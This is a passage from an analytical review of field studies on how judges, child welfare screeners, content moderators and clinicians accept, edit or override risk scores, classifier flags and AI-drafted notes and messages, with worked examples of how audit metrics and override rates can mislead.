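Public opinion also mattered, because judges may end up in the newspaper if they release someone who then hurts another person, but rarely if they detain someone unnecessarily. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited a score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". In the courtroom Esthappan observed, most hearings began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges said "despite the" score and gave their own reasons.

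These judges used the score to deflect blame from themselves, the reverse of a "moral crumple zone". They could do this because they chose when to mention the score, a choice that the staff who processed Robodebt notices in Australia did not have.

### What child welfare screeners knew

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers called screeners take reports of child abuse and neglect and recommend whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The county must investigate any report that scores 18 or more unless the supervisor overrides the tool and explains why in writing.

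For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions.

The screeners learned things from callers that were not in the county's databases. Repeated reports tended to raise a family's score, but a screener might learn that two parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other. The workers overrode one score that seemed high mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also sent a low-scoring family for investigation because the caller described worrying behavior by a visiting relative whom the tool had not counted.

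Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues studied the same office in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They found that these judgments narrowed the gap between the county's investigation rates for reports about Black and white children from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9%. The workers may not have intended this. In a GroupLens summary with the same title (2022), by the same research team, one worker dismisses an old prison term because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The two studies of this office share most of their authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

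Some disagreements came from a difference in purpose. The tool predicted events over two years, such as whether a child would enter foster care, and Cheng and colleagues found that it did this better than the workers. But many screeners thought their job was to decide whether the child was safe now. The tool's first version also showed only the highest score for any child in the report, so one child's history could determine the number for the whole family.

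The county told its workers little about how the tool calculated scores, because it feared that they would manipulate the inputs. Screeners still bet informally on scores, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They worked out a lot correctly, but some believed that more people in a report always meant a higher score, when extra children lowered it. One worker did manipulate the inputs mildly, by not going "super crazy on allegations" when entering data, to avoid raising a score unfairly.

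### How managers watched disagreement

An analytics team in Allegheny County held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the mandatory investigations. Workers knew of no official limit, but they sensed that they sometimes exceeded an unspoken one. "Someone's watching", one supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed a score against their own judgment.

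Overriding the tool also took work. The written explanation was meant to make supervisors reflect and to give the tool's maintainers useful feedback, but workers found it tedious and often heard nothing back. When someone did reply, it was often to explain why the score was right. Some workers gave up sending feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

These workers had inspected the case, concluded that the score was wrong and accepted it anyway, which is not quite rubber-stamping. The two failures look the same in an acceptance rate but need different remedies, because more training in spotting bad scores would not help a supervisor who has already spotted one.

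Caseworkers, who had to investigate every case a supervisor sent them, put the opposite pressure on supervisors by complaining about needless cases. The caseworkers could not see the scores, so a supervisor who had deferred to a high score could not easily explain the decision to them. Kawakami and colleagues watched one supervisor decline to investigate a case with a score of 13, partly to avoid burdening the caseworkers.

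### Lawyers checking AI drafts

Much less field evidence exists about lawyers who check AI-written research and drafts. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports a trial at a New Jersey public defenders' office, where experienced defenders asked 100 questions of NotebookLM, a tool that answers from documents its users supply. Of the answers, 66% had problems, including invented material, missing information and a poor grasp of legal context. The paper also cites interviews by Cheong and colleagues in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research output.

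Those defenders were evaluating a tool, so they had a reason to look for faults. A lawyer rushing to meet a filing deadline might not. The high error rate also makes lawyers less likely to accept the output unchecked, since one who keeps finding mistakes will probably either check everything or stop using the tool. A more accurate tool may be more dangerous because its occasional invented case is easier to miss.

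*Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) reports Zoom interviews with 22 legal professionals about three experimental AI tools. Twenty of them already used commercial assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. Interviews about prototypes can show what lawyers want from software, but not whether they open every case that a draft cites.

Little is known from observation about who in a law office checks AI drafts, or whether clients pay for the checking. Both could affect how well it is done. Suppose a draft cites 12 cases and an associate needs ten minutes to check each one. If the firm can bill those two hours at $300 an hour, it earns $600. If the client has agreed to a fixed fee, or refuses to pay someone to check a machine's work, the firm earns nothing for the same two hours. Under the incentive account, we would expect more thorough checking in the firm that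 bills by the hour. An observer using activity theory would also look at what happens when a junior associate finds a bad citation in a brief that a partner wants to file that afternoon.

### Why people ignored some advice and followed other advice

In these studies, disregard is at least as prominent as rubber-stamping, but it is far from universal. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with a pretrial tool's recommendations. It is unclear from that figure how many of them would have decided the same way without the tool.

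One reason people so often ignore these tools is that they have to make a decision anyway. A judge must pass sentence with or without a prompt on the form, and ignoring the prompt saves time. In Allegheny County, a hotline supervisor who rejected a score of 18 or more had to write an explanation and might draw the analytics team's attention, so agreeing was easier. This fits the expectation that people will approve more often when they must give a reason for disagreeing. Four of the judges Pruss interviewed worked in the same county and faced no consequences for ignoring their tool. But judges and hotline workers differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

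Professional independence left judges free to ignore advice, but it does not explain when they ignored it. Most judges in Pruss's study said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more than a prompt to order a report does. The pretrial judges were just as independent, yet they welcomed a score when they were short of time or needed political cover.

Weak enforcement better explains why people disregard these tools. According to research that Esthappan cites, Kentucky judges' use of a risk tool rose sharply, then fell as official support for it faded. But the Allegheny case suggests that stronger enforcement leads people to agree with a tool, which is different from reviewing its output carefully. Brayne and Christin found that fear of surveillance led to resistance among the police and court staff they studied.

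Divided responsibility helps explain whether people follow a score or override it. A pretrial judge answers publicly for releasing someone dangerous, so the judge has reason to cite a score that supports the decision. When a supervisor in Allegheny County accepted a score that seemed too high, the supervisor avoided an argument with the analytics team, but the family went through an investigation that a caseworker had to carry out.

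Activity theory can bring these causes together, and it explains more than the claim that professionals guard their autonomy. That claim can't explain why supervisors gave in to scores they thought were wrong, or why judges who liked risk tools ignored one that left their discretion intact. But Pruss found organizational causes without using activity theory, as did Kawakami and colleagues, so the theory mostly gives their findings a common vocabulary.

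The Allegheny workers stopped reporting problems after concluding that nobody used their reports. This is the closest match in the fieldwork to the prediction about feedback drawn from Leont'ev's hunt. It is still weak support, because managers were monitoring overrides at the same time and the workers were describing their own past behavior.

The evidence is mixed on the prediction that people resist AI more when it takes over their traditional work. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a result consistent with it: less experienced child abuse screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. But the senior workers may simply have known more. The judges' behavior is harder to explain with the theory. Pennsylvania's sentencing judges almost completely ignored a tool that took over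 none of their work, while pretrial judges made some use of scores that bore directly on their central decision. The tools' usefulness explains this difference better than whether they took over traditional work. Pretrial judges, with five minutes and little information on file, sometimes wanted a score, while the sentencing judges had almost no use for a reminder to order a report.

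## Field observation in content moderation

Companies that moderate social media commonly recheck some of each reviewer's decisions and grade the reviewer on the result, which courts and child welfare offices rarely do. This should make moderation a good place to study whether reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, though the grades measure agreement with an auditor, which is not quite the same as judging posts correctly.

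### How a post reaches a moderator

Platforms organize the work in different ways, but a post often takes a route like this:

1. The platform sets its standards, turns them into detailed guidelines for moderators and trains classifiers, which are programs that sort posts by the rule they may break.
2. A classifier flags a post, or a user reports it. Software removes some posts at this stage without involving a person.
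3. The other posts go into queues, such as one for hate speech and one for spam.
4. A moderator opens the post and chooses a policy label. Some moderators can then delete the post or ban the user, while others can only tag it for a more senior team.
5. The moderator goes on to the next post, with a target to meet.
6. A quality analyst rechecks some of the decisions.
7. The user may appeal, and a person or a program decides again.

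The first step follows Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Steps 2 to 6 mostly follow *Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023), a study of moderation work in India. Software can also help once a post is in the queue. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes tools that group near-identical posts and find the part of a video that may break a rule, so the moderator doesn't have to watch all of it.

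Platforms also use the moderators' labels to train their classifiers. If a moderator confirms a flag without looking, the classifier's prediction enters its training data as a human judgment.

### What machines decide alone

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. Fewer than six million removals began some other way. The 97% excludes videos that a program or a person considered and left up, so it doesn't mean that machines make 97% of the decisions.

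AI was doing half of all content review at Meta by June 2026, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The 90% in that title refers to staff, but in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, it refers to the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. The difference matters because, if the software takes the easy posts first, the last tenth of the posts could need far more than a tenth of the people.

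In March, Meta (2026) announced plans for AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as scams and drug sales where offenders keep changing their tactics. People will still have a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. This comparison doesn't establish how well people could do the job, because a team's results also depend on how long each person gets to spend on a post.

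Some material was supposed to bypass human moderators long before this. In 2019, moderators and managers in India told Ahmad that child sexual abuse and non-consensual pornography did not enter the manual queues. But Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator whom Elton interviewed, lists child sexual exploitation among the things moderators see, so filters evidently miss some of it.

### Nineteen seconds a post

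Sarah T. Roberts's *Behind the Screen* (2019) drew attention to paid content moderators. Roberts counts more than 100,000 of them, some of whom review thousands of items a day, and calls the work "rote, repetitive, quota-driven, queue based". In "Re-humanizing the platform" (2020), Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen argued that such conditions force moderators to work like machines. They proposed instead a "logic of care", in which moderators look after a community's culture over time as well as removing prohibited posts.

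*To let content be or not be* (2025), a more recent field study by Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, shows what moderators do with a machine's flags. The researchers interviewed 16 commercial moderators in India, some of whom shared their screens while they worked. The moderators typically had 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds per item without breaks, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). They also had to be at least 95% accurate, according to the researchers' own summary, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025).

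One moderator worked with software that highlighted suspect words in yellow. Her supervisor had told her to make sure no highlighted words stayed on a profile. The researchers watched her delete them without considering the context, although platforms employ people partly to judge context. She was rubber-stamping the AI's flags, as her supervisor had instructed.

Another moderator, who reviewed audio, kept up her pace by skipping items flagged for de-ranking, which makes a post less visible. De-ranking took four steps, while removing a post or ending a live stream took two. As a result, impersonations and similar content often stayed up until another moderator dealt with them. On some platforms, the same difference in steps led moderators to remove posts they should only have de-ranked.

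These two cases fit the assumption that reviewers follow an AI's output when that is the quickest way to finish and disregard it when it isn't. The moderators did similar work under similar pressure, but the flags took different amounts of effort to handle. As with the radiologists, though, effort explains this without activity theory.

The theory better explains another observation. Over time, the moderators reduced long guidelines to a short list of "dos and don'ts" that covered obvious violations. In Leont'ev's terms, an action had become an operation. Such a list works on the posts it was made for, but it also makes moderators likely to misjudge an unusual post without noticing that it is unusual.

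Chatterjee and colleagues interpret their findings through theories of how people make sense of situations, and conclude that moderators' decisions are "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". Sixteen interviews can't establish how common any of these habits are. But the researchers saw some of them on screen, which is better evidence than a moderator's own account.

Other moderators report similar pressure. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* quotes one who told the labor-rights group Equidem that he handles 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so either the shift includes a lot of other work or the time limit is tighter than the quota requires.

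Saving time is also a poor measure of whether AI helps, because a moderator who approved machine transcripts without reading them would save more time than one who checked them. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021) describes a field trial on voice-based forums in which moderators used a stopwatch to time tasks that the software could partly do for them, such as transcribing a recording.

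### What a quality score rewards

Suppose a moderator thinks a flagged insult is a joke between friends but expects seven out of ten auditors to call it harassment. The moderator has a 30% chance of agreeing with the auditor by leaving it up and a 70% chance by removing it. A moderator who cares only about the score should choose the label that the auditor is most likely to choose.

A platform can reasonably answer that it intends this, because it wants thousands of moderators to apply one policy rather than their personal opinions. If the auditors apply the policy correctly, a moderator who correctly guesses the auditor's label also chooses the label the policy requires.

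But auditors differ too. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) warns that their judgments are also subjective and that it is hard to keep independent reviewers consistent. This matters most for borderline posts. Let *b* be the share of borderline posts in a queue and *a* the moderator's rate of agreement with the auditor on those posts. If the two agree on 99% of the clear posts, then:

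score = (1 − *b*) × 99% + *b* × *a*

The table applies this to some invented cases.

| Moderator | Borderline posts | Agreement on them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every post carefully | 20% | 70% | 93.2% |
| Has learned which way the auditor leans | 20% | 85% | 96.2% |
| Judges carefully but skips half the borderline posts | 11% | 70% | 95.8% |
| Judges every post carefully after AI takes four-fifths of the clear ones | 56% | 70% | 82.9% |

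With a 95% target, the first moderator fails. The second and third pass, though neither is a better judge of posts. In the last row, which is relevant to Meta's plan, a careful moderator's score drops by ten points because the software now handles the easy posts. A platform that automates the clear cases and keeps its old accuracy target would penalize moderators for having harder posts to judge.

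The audit can also miss errors that the moderator and the auditor share. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the tools often separate a post from the conversation around it. If the auditor also sees the post without that context, both may call a harmless remark a violation, and the auditor will mark the moderator's decision as correct. The moderator could then have a very high quality score despite a very low detection rate.

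*Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, lists an action "based on the wrong policy" as a type of error. A moderator who correctly removes a video can therefore still lose points by filing it under harassment when the auditor would have chosen hate speech. This gives moderators another reason to learn the auditor's habits.

Field studies suggest, but do not prove, that moderators guess the expected label. The Indian moderators shaped their decisions around keeping their jobs, and preferred content they could handle quickly without drawing a supervisor's attention. The moderator who deleted the highlighted words did not have to guess, because her supervisor had told her what to do. Lack of time could explain most of the other evidence. To separate guessing from haste, a researcher could give moderators plenty of time and ask for their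 private opinion of each post as well as the label they submit. If the two answers differed more on posts that an auditor would grade, the audit score would be the likely cause.

### Volunteers who write the rules

On Reddit, volunteers create and run communities called subreddits and set local rules within the company's general policy. Many use Automoderator, a program that removes or flags posts according to rules the moderators write. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. The interviewees came from five busy subreddits, according to a student's notes on the study (Frantz, 2020).

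When Automod removes innocent posts, a moderator who can edit its rules can fix the cause. The Indian moderator whose software highlighted words in yellow could only follow the highlighting or risk trouble with her supervisor. For volunteers, changing the system is a normal part of the role. Seering et al. (2019) studied volunteer moderators on several platforms and treat deciding how to change the way a community is run as one of three main processes in the work.

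This control doesn't necessarily save volunteers work. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a research review, notes that they must keep updating Automod as users change their behavior and language, and must answer many messages from people it banned by mistake. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) adds that they often have to review what the tool has deleted or flagged. An appeal from an angry user is unpleasant, but the volunteer learns from it that a rule isn't working as intended.

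Volunteers also don't seem to lose interest when a machine does part of the job. *The effects of machine powered content modereation* (2022) used data from 156 subreddits and found that moderators did 20.2% more corrective and 14.9% more supportive work with members after delegating work to machines. Correcting members is different from correcting the software, so the increase doesn't show that moderators checked the software better. Still, it counts against the idea that people inevitably step back when automation arrives.

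The contrast between the paid moderators in India and Reddit's volunteers looks like good support for the prediction that working arrangements change how people review, but too much else differs:

- The paid moderators need the wages and can lose their jobs, while volunteers chose the work and can leave at little cost.
- Volunteers usually know their community. The moderators in India reviewed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East.
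- Automod follows written rules that a moderator can read, whereas a classifier may give no reason for a flag.
- The paid moderators had fixed quotas, and the posts they saw were often more disturbing.

Any of these could explain why volunteers pay more attention to their tool's mistakes. These studies also do not report what share of the mistakes either group catches. So the comparison is consistent with the prediction but does not test it.

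In-house teams would make a fairer comparison with outsourced moderators, because both are paid. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed the in-house moderators of a mid-size platform, who check the platform's models and step in when the models fail. King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) describes the moderation team at Care Opinion, a British non-profit site where patients review their healthcare. These moderators try to stay emotionally engaged with distressing stories to protect vulnerable users. A moderator with 19 seconds per post could hardly do the same, but a small site with a social mission also attracts different people and receives different posts.

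A researcher could run a better test on Reddit by following volunteers on the same team before and after they gain permission to edit Automod's rules. Their community, posts and lack of pay would stay the same. If they caught more of Automod's mistakes afterwards, control over the tool would be the most likely reason.

### The platform and the contractor

Ahmad's interviews show why moderators who work for contractors have so little control. Between January and April 2019, Ahmad held 35 interviews in India, including nine with moderators and six with managers at the outsourcing firms. The others were mainly with trade unions and civil society groups. International platforms did not take part, so the evidence about their side comes from people who work for them indirectly.

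A service level agreement between the platform and the contractor divides the work. The platform generally handles training and policy, and either supplies the moderation software or sets strict standards for it. The contractor hires and pays the moderators and deals with leave, discipline and disputes. The agreement measures the service by things that are easy to count, such as the number of posts and the time taken.

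A moderator who misses the targets is first warned, then moved to more basic work, and eventually fired. Moderators sign non-disclosure agreements, and their job titles may not mention moderation. Ahmad and Krzywdzinski (2022), in *Moderating in Obscurity*, recorded titles such as "system analyst" and "process executive".

Activity theory treats the platform and the contractor as two linked activity systems with different objects. The platform needs a site that users, advertisers and governments will tolerate, while the contractor needs to fulfill the agreement. A careful decision serves the platform, but the contractor benefits from it only if it counts toward a target. The moderator has to deal with this conflict every 19 seconds. Engeström calls this kind of conflict between neighboring activities a quaternary contradiction.

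The division also leaves the people who notice a problem without the power to fix it. A contractor's moderator might find that de-ranking takes too many steps, as the audio moderator did at an Indian platform. The contractor could lower the moderator's target if the platform agreed, but the number of steps depends on the platform's software. The platforms in Ahmad's study played no part in disputes between moderators and contractors. Moderators who only tag posts have even less power because, like the beaters in Leont'ev's hunt, they do one part of the work and someone else makes the decision.

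At a full minute per post, the 1,500 posts that one moderator now reviews in a shift would take 25 hours, or about three shifts. The contractor would have to pay for the extra shifts itself or persuade the platform to pay. This supports Warmington's objection that some apparent misfits at work are really conflicts over how much labor an employer can get for a wage.

Economics can explain the haste with fewer concepts than activity theory: the agreement rewards volume, so the contractor delivers volume. Activity theory is more useful for deciding what to change, because it directs attention to which company controls each part of the work. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend that platforms require the same number of steps for each kind of action. Trying this would be an inexpensive way to test why moderators do not de-rank posts as instructed. If they began to do so, the number of steps was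 the obstacle. If they still did not, the targets or the fear of a bad score would be more likely causes.

Platforms are instead starting to cut out contractors. Meta says it will rely less on outside vendors and strengthen its internal systems and workforce. TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. A year later, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported that cuts at the two companies had affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain, with some of the work moving elsewhere and more of it going to AI. Bringing review in-house could let reviewers who find a classifier's errors talk directly to the people who can correct them. Reviewers will also face a harder mix of posts than before, so they will need more time for each one.

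## Records of what reviewers changed and overrode

Researchers can use stored records to count how often large numbers of reviewers changed or rejected an AI's output, without asking the reviewers. A hospital's record system can keep every AI draft alongside the note the doctor signed, and courts and platforms keep similar records of scores, decisions and appeals. Observing people at work, by comparison, takes months and covers a few dozen of them.

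People's reports of their own work can be very inaccurate. At Hawaii Pacific Health, 79 clinicians tried an AI scribe for three months. Harvey, Morita and colleagues report in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* that the share who said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 32% to 8%. The record system's timings showed after-hours work falling by less than four minutes a day among frequent users, a change that could have been due to chance.

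### Edits to AI-drafted notes

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe to help write 7,545 visit notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports two sets of data from this pilot. The vendor calculated how much of the text physicians had changed in 960 of the notes. Separately, the physicians checked 356 drafts from their own visits for errors and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected.

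Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the 960 notes exactly as the AI had written them. Of the assessed drafts, 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If that rate held for the whole pilot, about 400 drafts contained such an error.

These figures don't show that physicians signed one note in seven without reading it. Of the assessed drafts, 68% raised no concern, so a physician who read every word could have left far more than 14.9% unchanged. If the 960 notes were similar to the 356, physicians edited at least 53% of all notes even though the drafts were sound.

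The pilot also did not link the edits to the errors. If the 143 unedited notes had serious errors at the same rate as the assessed drafts, about eight patients had a serious error go into their records, but the number could be zero if physicians left those notes alone because they had read them and found nothing wrong.

The physicians' editing habits varied widely. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%, although they worked for the same health system and used the same tool. This suggests that the workplace doesn't fully explain how much they edited, but their schedules and patients may also have differed. The physician who edited more was not necessarily more careful.

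All 31 physicians had volunteered, so they were probably keener than most. Each was asked to assess 20 drafts, but the median physician assessed 11, despite regular reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

Larger datasets come from the University of California, Irvine. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 drafted note sections with the final versions, counting only lay and medical terms. Of the 207 clinicians with enough notes to analyze, only four showed no change in any section. The great majority were moderate editors, who showed no change in about 5.5% of their sections. The frequency of both kinds of term fell by more than a quarter overall, which means that much of the editing was deletion.

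Much of the editing also concerned facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits from 200 notes. Forty percent of the edits involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medications, while only 7.2% involved style. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't show how many clinicians signed a note without changing anything.

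Clinicians also changed how certain the notes sounded. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, looked at passages that clinicians had reworded in 62,811 sections. Clinicians added hedges such as "possibly" in 4,803 sections where those passages had none, and removed all hedges from the passages in 3,135. Adding hedges could protect patients, because an AI scribe may present a diagnosis as settled when the doctor was only considering it. It could also protect the doctor. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, one clinician described writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out differently.

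The Irvine studies share several researchers and come from one health system, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. Doctors elsewhere edited differently. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, they added a median of 50 words per note across 248 notes and deleted a median of zero. Doctors repair omissions by adding words, and omissions were also the most common kind of error at Davis, affecting 18% of the assessed drafts. Because removing something the AI invented means deleting words, the few deletions could mean that the scribe invented little, or that the doctors didn't notice when it did.

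Telling which requires counting the errors before and after review. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research on notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. So people can catch most of a machine's mistakes in a document. But that software made mistakes often, so the result may not carry over to an AI scribe whose drafts are usually accurate.

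### Draft replies to patients

Clinicians mostly ignore AI-drafted messages, unlike AI-drafted notes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the logs of 75 staff at a large New York health system, who used the AI's draft 19.4% of the time. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response.

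At a hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, counting clicks would have made clinicians' use of AI drafts look more than twice as high as it was. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. Only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, had at least a 10% match with the draft. In the other replies that clinicians started from a draft, they discarded nearly all of it.

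These clinicians lost very little time by ignoring the drafts. Replies written from scratch had a median length of 34 words and took a median of 157 seconds in total, compared with 153 seconds for replies that kept a good part of the draft. Clinicians who used the draft spent less time typing but took longer to start. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a similar result among primary care physicians, whose reading time increased with access to drafts while their reply time did not change.

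The contrast between notes and messages fits the assumption that reviewers take the quickest way to finish. A visit note is long and the doctor has to produce one, so even a flawed draft saves typing, while a two-line reply is easy to write without help. Draft quality could also explain the difference, because both message studies used data from 2023 and 2024, and the New York staff used drafts more often after the hospital improved the prompts.

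### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals have much longer experience with software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Most of these systems use fixed rules instead of machine learning, but doctors still have to accept or override their suggestions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%.

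The same review describes a medical center where a later check found 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant, so overriding most alerts is not necessarily negligent. Suppose two doctors each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 80 matter, and each overrides 870.

| | Alerts overridden | Important alerts heeded | Unimportant alerts heeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 870 | 80 of 80 | 50 |
| Doctor B | 870 | 0 of 80 | 130 |

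Both doctors override 87% of alerts. Doctor A's decisions are almost ideal, but Doctor B would do less harm by choosing at random. A doctor who judged every alert perfectly would override 92%.

In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists examined 647 alerts and found the content of 17.3% inappropriate, including 28 that warned about potassium in products that contain very little of it. An alert can also be medically correct but reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asks hospital staff to verify a new inpatient's home medications, but also appears to outpatient clinicians who open the record and can only dismiss it.

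*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* provides the best evidence that doctors choose which alerts to override. The alerts warned that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but about 4% (37 of 949, calculated from the published counts) when the patient had not. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the more severe form of the genetic trait.

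People who dismissed alerts by reflex would not produce this pattern. The rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, with no significant trend in between. That counts against the idea that people inevitably stop paying attention to a warning they see often, although doctors may see this alert too rarely for dismissing it to become a habit. None of this proves the overrides were right, because a patient who tolerated a drug last year can still be harmed by it.

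Doctors may well dismiss other alerts by reflex. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that override rates can exceed 90% and argues that repeated false alarms make overriding a habit, so doctors miss the true ones. In Leont'ev's terms, dismissing the alert has become an operation. The argument is plausible, but a high override rate cannot confirm it, since Doctor A also has a high override rate.

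The rules attached to an alert also affect how often it stops a prescription. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* examined a hospital whose software had three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital presumably kept mandatory alerts for the most dangerous prescriptions, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the seriousness of the problem. Even so, a hospital that measured compliance with mandatory alerts would learn more about its software settings than about its doctors' judgment. Finding out whether redesigned alerts improve review would require evidence from before and after a change.

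### Bail and sentencing

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of every bail decision. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the law's effects. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

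Kentucky judges came to agree with the tool less, whereas agreement should have grown if reviewers generally drifted into approving whatever a computer recommended. In activity theory, this would be a tertiary contradiction, a conflict between the old way of working and the new one. A simpler explanation is that judges get blamed for releasing someone who commits a crime. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial rose along with the releases, so the judges may also have had reason to doubt the policy.

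Virginia gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing people convicted of felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to defendants with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

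Part of the reason was how judges treated young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A researcher who counted each lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old as a failure to heed the score would misread a deliberate choice. The tool predicts future crime, while the judge also has to decide what punishment someone deserves. Activity theory's concept of the object is useful here because the judge's purpose in sentencing differs from the tool's. Better training in reading scores would not remove that difference.

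### Risk scores that a fault made wrong

None of these records shows which outputs were wrong, but a technical fault in Allegheny County's child welfare tool allowed researchers to identify incorrect risk scores. For some reports of abuse or neglect, the software miscalculated information used in the score, so hotline screeners saw a score that was too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions.

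Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where going against it required a supervisor's approval.

Even a screener who never looked at the scores would agree more often with the correct ones, because the screener's decisions and the correct scores both reflect the facts of the family's case. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it. They most likely used the scores and also relied on what they knew from callers and county records, as the county's screeners later described in interviews.

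This is strong evidence against a general drift toward approval, since it comes from real decisions about children rather than a test. But it covers only one office in the tool's early years, and screeners who were less likely to follow wrong scores could still have followed many of them. The screeners also had their own information about the case, which many reviewers lack. A doctor who checks a draft at the end of the day has only a memory of the visit to compare it with.

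### Appeals against moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users contest moderation decisions, and to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Platforms may not rely on automation alone to decide these complaints and must have qualified staff supervise the process. According to the European Commission, users have contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since 2024, and platforms reversed roughly 30% of them.

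The 30% is the share of appealed removals that were reversed, not the share of all removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 30 users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, along with 70 whose posts were rightly removed, a perfect appeals team will reverse 30% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all removals were wrong. If users whose posts were rightly removed stop appealing, the reversal rate will rise even though moderation hasn't changed.

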